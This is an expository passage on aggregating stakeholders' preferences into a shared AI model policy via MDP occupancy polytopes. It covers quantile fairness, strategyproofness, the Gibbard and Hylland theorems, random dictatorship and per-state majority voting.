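The rules so far choose from a short list of policies or decide each setting separately. Both approaches struggle when a model acts in several steps, because each action affects which situations the model meets later, and the number of possible policies grows quickly. A system with 243 situations and 6 possible actions in each has about 10¹⁸⁹ policies, even counting only those that never act at random, which is too many for any stakeholder to rank. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids the ranking by treating policies as points in a solid shape and using volumes where a voting rule would count ranks.

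### From a policy to shares of time

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models acting over time using states, actions, the probability of each next state after an action, and rewards. Here the stakeholders share everything except the rewards, which each stakeholder sets separately. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

In a simple example, a model has two states. In the first, a request arrives and the model either stops or helps. If it stops, the next request arrives. If it helps, it enters the second state, where it gives a general explanation (A) or full instructions (B), and then the next request arrives. Each action takes one step. Without randomness, there are three distinct policies: stop, help-A and help-B.

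The *occupancy measure* of a policy, d(s, a), is the long-run share of time it spends taking action a in state s. Suppose the model helps with half of all requests and gives A in three quarters of those cases. Two requests take three steps on average, so the shares are 1/3 for stopping, 1/3 for helping, 1/4 for A and 1/12 for B.

The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. They must also satisfy a *flow constraint* for every state s:

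Σₐ d(s, a) = Σₛ′ Σₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′)

The left side is the share of time spent in s. On the right, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s, so the sum is the share of steps that lead into s. In the example, the share for helping therefore equals the shares for A and B combined. If future rewards are discounted, the constraint also includes the probability of starting in s.

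All these conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex solid with flat faces, the *occupancy polytope*. For the two-state model it is a triangle with stop, help-A and help-B at its corners. Each point in the triangle is given by the shares of time spent on requests handled in each of the three ways. A helped request takes two steps, so the policy above has shares of 1/3 for stop, 1/2 for help-A and 1/6 for help-B.

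A stakeholder's *return* is its average reward per step, which is the sum over all state-action pairs of d(s, a) times its reward for that pair. Return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. Suppose a hospital's reward is 1 for stopping, 1.4 for A and 0 for everything else. Its return is 1 from stop and 0 from help-B. Its return from help-A is 0.7, because that policy spends half its time on A. The mixed policy gives the hospital 1/3 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.7, or about 0.68.

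We can recover a policy from its occupancy measure by dividing the share for each action by the total for its state. In the example, the probability of helping is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, and the probability of A in the second state is (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4. If the model never reaches a state, any action will do there. Shares of time can differ from action probabilities. The point halfway between stop and help-A gives half of the time to each policy, but the model then helps with only a third of requests.

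Occupancy measures record only averages. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller assigns an unpleasant task to one of two people, twice. It could flip a coin each time, or flip one coin to decide who goes first and then alternate. Each person's expected burden is the same either way, but only alternating ensures that nobody gets the task twice. The framework can't represent the preferences of a stakeholder who cares about that difference unless the states also record what has happened so far.

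### Percentiles in place of rewards

Adding up rewards would again favour whoever claimed to care most, even though multiplying all of a stakeholder's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policies it prefers. Alamdari and colleagues therefore want rules that ignore the scale of rewards. They normalise each stakeholder's returns so that the stakeholder's worst policy gives 0 and its best gives 1. They then give each policy a percentile for each stakeholder, which is the fraction of the polytope's volume made up of policies that give that stakeholder no higher a return.

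Suppose the hospital shares the two-state model with a university and a firm.

| Normalised return | Stop | Help-A | Help-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| University | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Firm | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

In a triangle, if the middle policy gives a stakeholder a return of m, then a return of v has percentile v²/m when v is at most m, and 1 − (1 − v)²/(1 − m) when v is higher. An equal mixture of the three policies gives the hospital a return of about 0.57, which is at the 46th percentile. The rest of this section applies each rule to these three stakeholders.

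### A veto for every group

Moulin's *proportional veto core* is the set of policies that no group of stakeholders can block, when each group has veto power in proportion to its size. A group with a share k of the stakeholders can block a policy if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives and that set contains more than 1 − k of all policies. For example, 60 per cent of stakeholders can block a policy if they agree that every policy in a set containing more than 40 per cent of all policies is better. Alamdari and colleagues measure the set's share of policies by volume and require it to exceed 1 − k by a small margin, ε.

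To find such a policy, the n stakeholders take turns removing slightly less than 1/n of the polytope's volume each, starting with the remaining policies they like least. The rule then selects the remaining policy with the highest total return. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain why taking turns works. If a policy survives, each member of a group has removed only policies that the member likes no better than that one. The policies that all members prefer to it therefore lie outside everything the group removed, which leaves too little volume for a block.

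Chooi and colleagues also show that, with infinitely many options, the core can be empty without the margin. In their example, everyone prefers higher numbers, so every option has a better one. A polytope always includes its best points, so the margin matters here mainly because the volumes are estimates.

The choice of what to measure is a more serious issue. Chooi and colleagues, who study how to choose a written statement from an unlimited supply, point out that the distribution over options determines how much influence each group has, so participants need to find it acceptable. Volume in the occupancy polytope is not neutral, because it depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the designer splits B into two versions that differ only in formatting, which nobody cares about. The triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the fraction of policies that give more than half of the time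 to B rises from a quarter to a half. The university and the firm, which value B, then need less agreement on other policies to block an option.

### The 1/e guarantee

A policy is *q-quantile fair* if every stakeholder ranks it at or above percentile q. Alamdari and colleagues prove that every MDP has a policy with q of at least 1/e (about 37 per cent), however many stakeholders there are and whatever they want.

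Their proof uses the policy at the *centroid*, the polytope's centre of mass. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex solid in d dimensions leaves at least (d/(d + 1))ᵈ of the volume on each side. This fraction falls towards 1/e as d grows. Because return is linear, the policies that give a stakeholder the same return as the centroid form such a cut. At least that fraction of all policies is therefore no better for the stakeholder than the centroid. For a triangle, where d = 2, the guarantee is 4/9, or 44 per cent. The centroid of the example is at the 46th percentile for the hospital, the 50th for the university and the 47th for the firm.

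No larger fraction is possible in general. Suppose there is one state with ℓ actions, and each of ℓ stakeholders opposes a different action. Whatever the policy, at least one stakeholder sees the action it opposes used with a probability of 1/ℓ or more. Its percentile is then at most ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which is exactly Grünbaum's bound. (The proof in *Policy Aggregation* has each stakeholder favour a different action. An equal mixture would then reach a percentile of 50 to 63 for everyone, so the preferences have to be reversed.)

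Always choosing the centroid is strategyproof, because the centroid doesn't depend on anybody's report, and it keeps the 1/e guarantee. But under this rule the model would stop only a third of the time even if all three organisations wanted it always to stop. Alamdari and colleagues instead look for the highest q that any policy can achieve. Each value of q sets a minimum return for every stakeholder, and a linear programme can quickly check whether any policy meets all the minimums. In the example, this *max-quantile* rule gives 35 per cent of the time to stop, 33 to help-A and 32 to help-B, which puts everyone at about the 48th percentile, hardly better than the centroid. The gain would be larger if the stakeholders agreed on more.

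When several policies meet the same minimums, Alamdari and colleagues choose one with the highest total return. The chosen policy is Pareto efficient, because any policy that was better for someone and worse for nobody would also meet the minimums and have a higher total return.

### Approvals, Borda counts and what they cost to compute

Under *α-approval*, a stakeholder approves every policy at or above percentile α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. When α = 1, each stakeholder approves only its best policies, so the rule is plurality voting.

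A *Borda count* on a list of policies gives each policy a point for every policy ranked below it. In the polytope, a policy's score is the sum of the percentiles at which the stakeholders rank it. Quantile fairness guarantees a reasonable Borda score, since with n stakeholders a q-quantile fair policy gets at least qn out of a possible n.

When α is at most 1/e, some policy has everybody's approval, and a linear programme finds it once the volumes are known. But Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding a plurality winner is NP-hard, meaning that no method is likely to solve every large case in a reasonable time. They turn any network of points and links into an MDP with one state per link and one stakeholder per point. In each state, the model must favour one of the two stakeholders that the link connects. A policy can be ideal for two stakeholders only if no link joins them, so finding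 the plurality winner also finds the largest set of points with no links between them. This set is known to be hard to find or even approximate. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee substantially more than a fraction 1/√n of the maximum number of approvals.

The problem remains NP-hard for any α above 7/8. In the proof, each stakeholder cares about one action in each of two states, and the stakeholder's return is the sum of the probabilities that the policy takes those actions. Percentile 7/8 corresponds to a sum of 1.5, and any higher sum requires both probabilities to exceed 1/2. Approval therefore depends on a yes-or-no choice in each state, as in a known hard problem about logical clauses. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that computing Borda is also NP-hard, but they leave the question open.

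These results concern the worst case. For problems of moderate size, Alamdari and colleagues use standard optimisation software, with one yes-or-no variable per stakeholder for α-approval. They say that scaling beyond thousands of stakeholders, states and actions will need better algorithms. A designer could therefore apply these rules to a coarse description of a model's behaviour, such as what it does with each type of request, but not to every sentence it might write.

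### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compared the rules on a simulated system that inspects five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step, the system inspects one warehouse or none, so there are 6 actions. An inspection returns the warehouse to normal, while the others may get worse. Each agent loses reward when an incident occurs in a warehouse it values, and a random factor scales each agent's losses. In one version, five agents each value a different warehouse, and in the other, ten agents value random subsets. They averaged the results over ten simulated cases and estimated percentiles from 500,000 random policies.

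They measured the results in normalised returns. The *Gini index* is 0 when all agents do equally well and rises with inequality. *Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of the agents' returns, so it is low if anyone does very badly. The two measures are more informative together, because a low Gini index alone can mean that everyone does equally badly. Hall and colleagues point out that costs of 3 and 3 score better on the index than costs of 1 and 2.

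| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

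Max-quantile gives the most equal results in both versions. With ten agents, Borda has higher Nash welfare, but by only slightly more than the standard error of either figure. Plurality, which is not in the table, fully satisfied one agent's preferences and disregarded almost everyone else's.

The first two rules use raw rewards, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents different reward scales. The rules' poor results show that scale matters, but the experiment doesn't include a sum of normalised returns, which might have done much better. The researchers also took every agent's rewards as given, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether agents would report them honestly.

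### A lie that survives normalisation

Normalising rewards stops a stakeholder from gaining by multiplying all its rewards by the same number, but the stakeholder can still misstate how good its second choice is.

Suppose the rule selects the policy with the highest sum of normalised returns. With honest reports from the hospital, university and firm, stop scores 1 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.6, help-A scores 0.7 + 1 + 0 = 1.7 and help-B scores 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so help-A wins. If the hospital reports (1, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0.7, 0), help-A's score falls to 1.0 and stop wins, which raises the hospital's true return from 0.7 to 1. The false report still runs from 0 to 1, so normalising leaves it unchanged. The same example applies to a model with one state and three actions, whose polytope is also a triangle.

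Hall and colleagues describe a related weakness. When a rule divides each person's costs by the range of those costs, a change in the costs of an option that isn't chosen can alter the ranking of two others. In their example, two people's costs are 2 and 4 for option x, 4 and 2 for y, and 3 and 3 for z. Dividing by the ranges leaves x and y tied. If only the costs of z change, to 1 and 8, x beats y. Even a designer who believes every report could therefore sway the result by choosing which options to include.

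### The same move against volumes

Percentiles discard more information than normalised returns, but a rule still has to calculate them from each stakeholder's own report. In the example, the hospital can gain under every volume-based rule by changing only its reported return from help-A. The figures for the veto rule assume that the hospital removes policies first and the firm last, with a negligible margin. For 80% approval, ties go to the policy with the highest total of normalised returns. The mixtures list the rounded percentages of time for stop, help-A and help-B.

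| Rule | Result if honest | Hospital's return | False value for help-A | Result after the lie | Hospital's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of normalised returns | 0, 100, 0 | 0.700 | 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 1.000 |
| Borda | 18, 82, 0 | 0.753 | 0.5 | 79, 0, 21 | 0.789 |
| 80% approval | 18, 82, 0 | 0.755 | 0.65 | 24, 76, 0 | 0.773 |
| Max-quantile | 35, 33, 32 | 0.577 | 1 | 36, 33, 32 | 0.587 |
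| Taking turns to veto | 31, 24, 44 | 0.483 | 1 | 29, 29, 42 | 0.491 |

The lie works under Borda much as it does under the sum. With honest reports, the best mixture of stop and help-A scores 1.753, and the best mixture of stop and help-B scores 1.649. When the hospital understates help-A, mixtures that rely on help-A drop in its reported ranking. The best score with help-A falls to 1.632 and the best with help-B rises to 1.684, so the rule switches to the help-B mixture, which stops most of the time.

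Under max-quantile, the hospital gains by overstating its second choice. If it claims to like help-A as much as stop, many more policies seem to suit it well, so the policy chosen under honest reports falls from the 48th to the 46th percentile of its reported ranking. The rule raises the lowest percentile among the stakeholders, so it moves the policy towards the hospital and leaves the other two worse off. The same lie also helps the hospital when the stakeholders take turns to veto policies. The hospital then removes only policies that give a lot of time to help-B. This changes what the university removes next and what is left for the firm.

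*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) provides a general test for strategyproofness that applies whenever the possible outcomes form a convex set and utilities are linear, as in the occupancy polytope. A rule is strategyproof if and only if it offers each stakeholder a menu of expected outcomes that depends only on the others' reports, and gives the stakeholder its true favourite from that menu. Every rule in the table fails this test. Under Borda, for instance, the hospital's menu contains both mixtures given the university's and the firm's reports, but the hospital gets the one it likes less if it reports honestly.

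The gains from lying under max-quantile and the veto rule are small here, about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is some reason to prefer those rules if no rule can be fully strategyproof, but a single example doesn't limit how large the gains could be elsewhere. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conjecture that no reasonable rule in their framework is strategyproof. The difficulty of computing a winner also offers little protection against lying, because every rule in the warehouse experiment ran in under ten minutes, and a stakeholder that knew the others' rewards could try many false reports.

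### Why approval by percentile doesn't protect honesty

α-approval counts votes as approval voting does, but it lacks the protection of dichotomous preferences, which stakeholders in an MDP can't have over the whole polytope. Return is linear, so it rises steadily along the line from a stakeholder's worst policy to its best. Wherever the rule draws the line for approval, some approved policies are better than others.

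The hospital's lie under 80% approval exploits this. The hospital and the university both approve the winning policy before and after the lie. By understating help-A, the hospital withdraws its approval from mixtures that stop less than 24% of the time, so the rule has to pick a policy the hospital likes better.

The percentile also prevents a stakeholder from reporting what it finds acceptable. At 80 per cent, every stakeholder approves exactly a fifth of the polytope, whether it finds nearly all policies acceptable or hardly any.

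### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Alamdari and colleagues reply that manipulation would be difficult if the group used *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer stakeholders' rewards from their actions instead of asking for them. To manipulate the outcome, a stakeholder would have to act so that the inferred rewards changed the percentiles, and thus the final policy, in its favour.

This would force members to give up some return to tell certain lies. Suppose the hospital wants to appear to value help-A as much as stop, which is the useful lie under max-quantile. It might have to use the two equally while the group observes it, for an average return of 0.85 instead of 1. The lie later gains it about 0.009 per step, so the hospital comes out ahead only if the shared policy stays in use for more than sixteen times as long as the observation, which a policy for a widely used model could easily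 do.

The hospital loses nothing by understating the value of help-A. Its best policy is to always stop, whether it values help-A at 0.7, 0.5 or 0. An inference method that assumes stakeholders act perfectly can't distinguish these values, so its estimate has to come from its other assumptions. A method can instead assume that people sometimes choose their second-best option, and do so more often the better that option is. The hospital can then appear to place little value on help-A by avoiding it completely while being observed, which also raises its own return during the observation.

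Hall and colleagues, writing about systems such as power grids, argue that a group can trust measured quantities because nobody can misreport them. They add that a measurement is only a model of what people want, so a result that is fair by the measurements can still be unfair given people's true costs. A meter that records how much solar power a household exports fits their description fairly well. An organisation's choices about how its own model should act are a different kind of measurement, because the organisation decides what the group observes.

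## Drawing one stakeholder at random

Under all the volume-based rules for choosing a policy in an MDP, the hospital could gain by lying. No stakeholder can gain by lying under a random dictatorship, which draws one stakeholder with fixed probabilities and adopts the policy it names as its favourite. A stakeholder's report matters only if that stakeholder is drawn, and it then gets the policy it named, so it does best to name its real favourite. Two theorems show that, under broad conditions, no other strategyproof rule is unanimous.

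### Gibbard's theorem on lotteries

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that turn rankings into a lottery. In the terms used here, he proved the following.

> Let A be a finite set of policies, and let f be a rule that selects a lottery over A for every combination of the stakeholders' strict rankings of A. If f is strategyproof, it is a mixture, with fixed probabilities, of *unilateral* rules, which use only one fixed stakeholder's report, and *duple* rules, which never select a policy outside a fixed pair.

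Honesty must again be best for any utilities that fit a stakeholder's true ranking, which is demanding. Suppose that swapping the hospital's third and fourth choices changes its chance of getting one of its top two. A hospital that cares almost only about those two would then report whichever order gave it the better chance, even if that order were false. In general, under a strategyproof rule, swapping two neighbouring policies in a ranking can change only the probabilities of those two.

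One mixture of duple rules draws two policies at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the earlier choice between referral, interview and answer, the interview was the Condorcet winner. It therefore wins both of its votes and is chosen with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 if the group draws one organisation at random instead. But the rule isn't unanimous. The vote would be between referral and answer a third of the time, even if all three organisations ranked the interview first.

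With three or more policies, unanimity leaves only random dictatorships. It rules out every duple rule, because all stakeholders might share a favourite outside the rule's pair. It also forces each unilateral rule to select its stakeholder's favourite, because the others might share that favourite and the rule's result can't depend on whether they do.

Strategyproof rules that allow only a little inefficiency must still be close to random dictatorship. In *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) consider strategyproof rules that may give some probability to a policy even when everyone prefers another one. If there are m policies and the probability of such a policy never exceeds (1 − ε)/m, the rule must behave as a random dictatorship with probability at least ε. With four policies and a limit of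 5 per cent, ε is 0.8. They also prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m. The vote between two random policies achieves this bound, which is 2 per cent when there are a hundred policies.

### Reporting how much one cares

Gibbard's rules use only rankings. The economist Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that we can't do better by asking for utilities, even though the hospital could then report that an interview is nearly as good as a referral. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) states his theorem in roughly this form.

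Suppose the set of policies is finite and has at least three members, and each stakeholder has a unique favourite and compares lotteries by expected utility. A rule that turns reported utilities into a lottery over policies is then strategyproof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

The proof is harder than Gibbard's because changing the reported utility of one policy could in principle change every probability. Dutta and his co-authors offered a simpler proof, but Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) explained in an erratum that it swaps two limits without justification. They could repair the step only by adding an assumption. The theorem doesn't depend on their proof, since Hylland had already proved it and *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences* (Nandeibam, 2013) proves a version that also allows ties.

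### From lotteries to policies

Hylland's theorem about lotteries applies directly to some MDPs. In an MDP with one state and three or more actions, such as referral, interview and answer, a policy assigns a probability to each action. The policy is therefore a lottery over actions, and a stakeholder's return is the lottery's expected reward. This makes a rule that turns reported rewards into a policy the kind of rule that Hylland studied. If every stakeholder has a unique favourite action, the only strategyproof and unanimous rules are random dictatorships.

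The same is true of the two-state model, whose polytope is also a triangle. Its corners are stop, help-A and help-B, and suitable rewards can give them any returns, so the corners can take the place of the three actions. The argument extends to any MDP whose polytope is a *simplex* (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their equivalent in higher dimensions). It also explains why all five rules tested on the triangle could be manipulated by lying. Each rule picks the shared favourite when everyone has the same one, but none is a random dictatorship.

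Alamdari and colleagues conjecture, by analogy with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that no reasonable rule for MDPs is strategyproof. Hylland's theorem partly settles this, because a rule that works in every MDP must work in those with one state. The answer depends on what "reasonable" means. If the rule only has to be unanimous and treat stakeholders alike, drawing one stakeholder at random with equal probabilities is a counterexample. If it must also be Pareto efficient, as the policies that Alamdari and colleagues recommend are, the conjecture is right.

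An argument from Gibbard's paper shows why. Suppose the hospital's returns are 1 from stop, 0.7 from help-A and 0 from help-B, and a security firm's are 0, 0.7 and 1. An equal draw gives each an expected return of 0.5, while help-A would give each 0.7. Changing the probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If the draw picks the hospital 90 per cent of the time, a hospital that values help-A at 0.95 would still prefer help-A for certain, and so would the firm, whose expected return from the draw is only 0.1. Similar preferences exist whenever neither stakeholder is certain to be picked. On a simplex, a strategyproof and Pareto efficient rule must therefore be an outright dictatorship. Polytopes of other shapes sometimes permit other rules.

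### Running the draw as one policy

The group doesn't have to hold an actual draw. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so the average of the favourites' occupancy measures gives every stakeholder exactly the return it would expect from the draw. Suppose stakeholder i has probability βᵢ, and its favourite policy spends a share dᵢ(s, a) of the time on action a in state s and dᵢ(s) in state s altogether. Reading the policy back from the average gives

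π(a | s) = Σᵢ βᵢ dᵢ(s, a) / Σᵢ βᵢ dᵢ(s)

In each state, a stakeholder's choice of action counts in proportion to βᵢ and to the time its favourite policy spends there.

For example, suppose there are two stakeholders, each drawn with probability 1/2. The first wants the model to help with every request and then give a general explanation (A). The second wants it to stop every time, but to give full instructions (B) if it is ever asked to choose between A and B.

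| Share of time | Stop | Help | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help, then A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Stop, and B if ever asked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two occupancy measures | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Result of averaging action probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the third row, the model helps with probability (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. When it helps, it always gives A, because neither favourite policy gives B.

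Averaging the action probabilities in each state gives a different result. The model then helps with half of all requests and gives B in half of those cases, so a quarter of requests receive full instructions. Suppose the first stakeholder cares only about the time spent on A and the second almost only about the time spent stopping. Each gets half of its best return if the group averages occupancy measures, but only about a third if it averages action probabilities.

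Tossing a coin for each request is also different, because the favourites may take different amounts of time, and a stakeholder can then gain by misreporting its favourite. Suppose the hospital, whose favourite is stopping, and a firm, whose favourite is help-B, toss a coin for each request. Stopping takes one step and help-B takes two, so stopping gets only a third of the time and the hospital's return is 0.33. If the hospital names help-A instead, both policies take two steps per request, help-A gets half of the time, and the hospital's return rises to 0.35. A group that cares about shares of requests and not of time can avoid this by modelling each request as a single step.

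Averaging the favourites is strategyproof here only because returns are linear. A stakeholder's report then adds the same amount to its return whatever the others report, and its true favourite adds the most. Without linear returns, averaging can reward exaggeration, as the mean rule for thresholds does. If the hospital's ideal was to stop 80 per cent of the time, and it disliked deviations in either direction, it would report 100 per cent to offset lower reports from the others. Drawing one stakeholder at random would still be strategyproof for such a hospital, because its report would never be averaged with anyone else's. Averaging avoids the gamble of a draw, but the designer has to be confident that returns are linear.

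### What the draw costs

If no return is negative, an equal draw among k stakeholders keeps at least 1/k of the highest possible social welfare. Each stakeholder has a 1/k chance of getting its favourite policy, which is worth at least as much to it as the policy with the highest welfare. Its expected return is therefore at least 1/k of its return from the highest-welfare policy. Summing these expected returns over all stakeholders gives the 1/k bound.

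The draw often does much better than this. For the hospital, university and firm from the earlier comparison of rules, it gives a total of 1.6, and the best possible total is 1.7. Their favourites are the three corners of the triangle, so the averaged policy is the centroid. But unlike a rule that always picks the centroid, the draw would choose stop if all three organisations wanted that.

The bound is tight. Suppose one of three stakeholders values its favourite at 100, the other two value theirs at 1, and none gets any value from another's favourite. The best total is 100, and the draw gives 34 on average. On a simplex with at least three corners, no strategyproof and unanimous rule for k stakeholders can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total. Any such rule is a random dictatorship, so some stakeholder is drawn with probability at most 1/k, and that stakeholder might be the one with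 by far the most at stake. A matching limit applies to rules that learn preferences from comparison labels. The bound also depends on where zero is set, and it fails if the group measures returns as gains over flipping a coin, because some returns are then negative.

If each stakeholder's returns are normalised to run from 0 to 1, the guarantee depends on the number of different favourites. Suppose nₐ of the n stakeholders share the favourite a. The draw selects a with probability nₐ/n, and those nₐ stakeholders then get 1 each, so the expected total is at least Σₐ nₐ²/n. With f different favourites, this sum is smallest, at n/f, when they have equal support. The best possible total is at most n, so the draw's expected total is at least 1/f of the best. With a thousand stakeholders and three different favourites, that is at least a third, whereas the first bound guarantees only a thousandth.

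The result can come close to this bound. Suppose 999 stakeholders are split equally between three favorite policies. Each values their favorite at 1, the other two at 0, and a fourth policy at 0.95. The fourth policy would give a total of about 949, but the draw never selects it because it is nobody's favorite, so the total is 333.

**Distances.** Suppose instead that each stakeholder's cost is its distance from the chosen policy in some space, which needn't be a line. Write d(i, x) for stakeholder i's distance from policy x, and let o be the policy with the smallest total distance. If the draw picks stakeholder j, its favourite t is no further from j than o is. For any other stakeholder i, going to t by way of o and j covers at most d(i, o) + 2d(j, o), so i's distance from t can't be more than that. Drawing j therefore adds at most 2d(j, o) to the cost of each of the other n − 1 stakeholders.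 On average over the draw, the total is at most

3 − 2/n

times the smallest possible, or 2.6 times for five stakeholders. The ratio reaches 2.6 if each of the five is at distance 1 from both its favourite and a shared compromise, and at distance 3 from everyone else's favourite. The draw then gives a total of 13, and the compromise gives 5.

If the group can choose any stakeholder's exact ideal, as it can with thresholds, the distance from j to t is zero and the factor falls to 2 − 2/n. For the five thresholds used earlier, the random draw gives an expected total distance of 1.28, compared with 0.9 at the median. A group setting a single threshold should use the median, but the draw also works when the policies don't lie on a line and so have no median.

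### Extreme policies and missed compromises

The draw could select a policy that everyone except the drawn stakeholder detests. Lederer cites a result by Benoît which implies that every strategyproof lottery rule carries this risk, since each has some chance of selecting a policy that all stakeholders but one rank last.

Suppose 999 stakeholders want the model to stop every time, and one wants help-B. With an equal draw, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the model will give full instructions to everyone who asks. If the group instead runs the draw as one policy, the model follows help-B 0.1 per cent of the time. No single stakeholder then decides how the whole system behaves, which seems a fair reply to the objection when occasional bad answers do little harm. But the expected number of bad answers is much the same. About 500 in every million requests would still get full instructions,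 and a determined user could keep asking until they got them.

Before anyone reports, a group with this worry could remove the most dangerous actions or limit the time the model may spend on them. The draw is still strategyproof over the policies that remain. But the group would need another procedure to agree on these restrictions, and stakeholders might be strategic about that too.

The draw also leaves out compromises that are nobody's favourite. Dutta and his co-authors give the example of a thousand voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. A random dictatorship never selects that second choice. Averaging the policies doesn't help, because the average contains only actions from somebody's favourite policy. If everyone values their own favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.9 and the other favourites at 0, each stakeholder gets 0.001 from the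 averaged policy. With the hospital and the security firm, the averaged policy sometimes stops and sometimes gives full instructions, but it never gives the general explanation that both would prefer to this mixture.

A rule can include the compromise only by using reports about second choices, which stakeholders may then misstate. It becomes possible if the designer knows that second choices are never too close to favourites. Dutta and colleagues construct such a rule for two stakeholders and three policies, with utilities from 0 to 1. When the favourites differ and both stakeholders value the third policy at 0.5 or more, the rule gives that policy some probability, taken equally from the two favourites. If no second choice can be worth more than 1 − η, this probability can be as high as

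η / (1 + η)

With η = 0.3, help-A could get up to 23 per cent of the time, and the hospital and the security firm would each get about 0.55 instead of 0.5. A higher probability would tempt a stakeholder whose real favourite is help-A to claim that it prefers stop, with help-A second, in order to reduce the time spent on help-B. The limit falls to zero as second choices get closer to favourites, so the rule gives a compromise the least probability when it would be most valuable.

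### Stakeholders with several favourites

Hylland's theorem, as stated above, assumes that every stakeholder has a unique favourite. This may often be untrue when the options are whole policies. For example, a hospital that cares only about medical questions is indifferent between policies that differ only on other questions.

Ties can make a simple draw wasteful. Suppose the hospital has two equal favourites, stop and help-A, and the university's favourite is help-A. If the draw picks the hospital and it names stop, the university loses and the hospital gains nothing. The group can avoid this with *random serial dictatorship*, which draws an order of all the stakeholders. The first narrows the policies down to its favourites, the second narrows those down to the ones it likes best, and so on. Nobody gains by lying, because each stakeholder gets its best choice from whatever remains at its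 turn. Gibbard used a fixed-order version, whose result depends on several stakeholders' reports and can be any policy, to show that his theorem fails when ballots may contain ties. He also pointed out that such a rule must still be a mixture of unilateral and duple rules whenever nobody reports a tie.

Random serial dictatorship can be inefficient, and sometimes the rankings alone are enough to show it. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) gives an example with four stakeholders and four policies, here called W, X, Y and Z.

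| Stakeholder | Best | Next | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | W and Y | X | Z | |
| Second | X and Z | W | Y | |
| Third | W | Z | X | Y |
| Fourth | X | Y | W | Z |

The rule gives W and X a probability of 5/12 each, and Y and Z 1/12 each. Y wins only when stakeholder 1 is drawn first and stakeholder 4 second, and Z wins only when stakeholder 2 is drawn first and stakeholder 3 second. All four stakeholders would prefer an equal lottery between W and X, for any utilities consistent with their rankings.

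Brandl and his co-authors prove that no other way of handling ties avoids this problem without creating another. With at least four stakeholders and four policies, a rule that treats all stakeholders alike, treats all policies alike, and matches the equal draw when favourites are unique cannot be both efficient and strategyproof. This holds even if strategyproofness rules out only lies that benefit the liar under every set of utilities consistent with their true ranking.

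Hylland and Nandeibam proved that when ties are possible, every strategyproof and unanimous rule is a *weak random dictatorship*. Each stakeholder has a fixed probability, which the rule may divide in any way among that stakeholder's favourites. But *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences* shows that some weak random dictatorships aren't strategyproof. For example, if a rule settled the hospital's tie by adding up the other stakeholders' reported returns, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

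Random serial dictatorship avoids that problem, and a group can also run it as one policy. For each order of stakeholders, a computer finds the first stakeholder's highest return, then the second's highest return among policies that give the first that return, and so on, using one linear programme per stakeholder. The group then averages the resulting occupancy measures. Ten stakeholders have about 3.6 million possible orders, but the group can average over a random sample of them. This is still strategyproof as long as nobody's report affects which orders are sampled, although a small sample may by chance favour some stakeholders.

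## Voting separately on each state or query

When the occupancy polytope is a simplex, Hylland's theorem allows only random dictatorships. Polytopes of other shapes allow more rules, including majority votes. The clearest case is a model whose actions do not affect the next state.

Suppose a hospital, a university and a firm share a model that receives requests about medicines, computer security and legal disputes. The three kinds arrive in fixed proportions whatever the model did before, and the model either answers or refuses. The share of time d(s) that it spends on requests of kind s is then the same under every policy, so the occupancy measure is

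d(s, a) = d(s) · π(a | s)

The group can set the probability of answering in each state anywhere from 0 to 1 without affecting the other states. The polytope is therefore a box, the product of one line segment per state. Its eight corners are the policies that always answer or always refuse in each state.

A stakeholder's return is a sum with one term per state, so its preferences are separable. For example, whether a stakeholder wants the model to answer legal questions doesn't depend on how the model handles questions about medicines. The group can therefore hold a majority vote in each state. A stakeholder's vote in a state affects only that state's term, and when there are two actions, voting for the one it likes less can never help it. The rule is therefore strategyproof without a dictator or a lottery.

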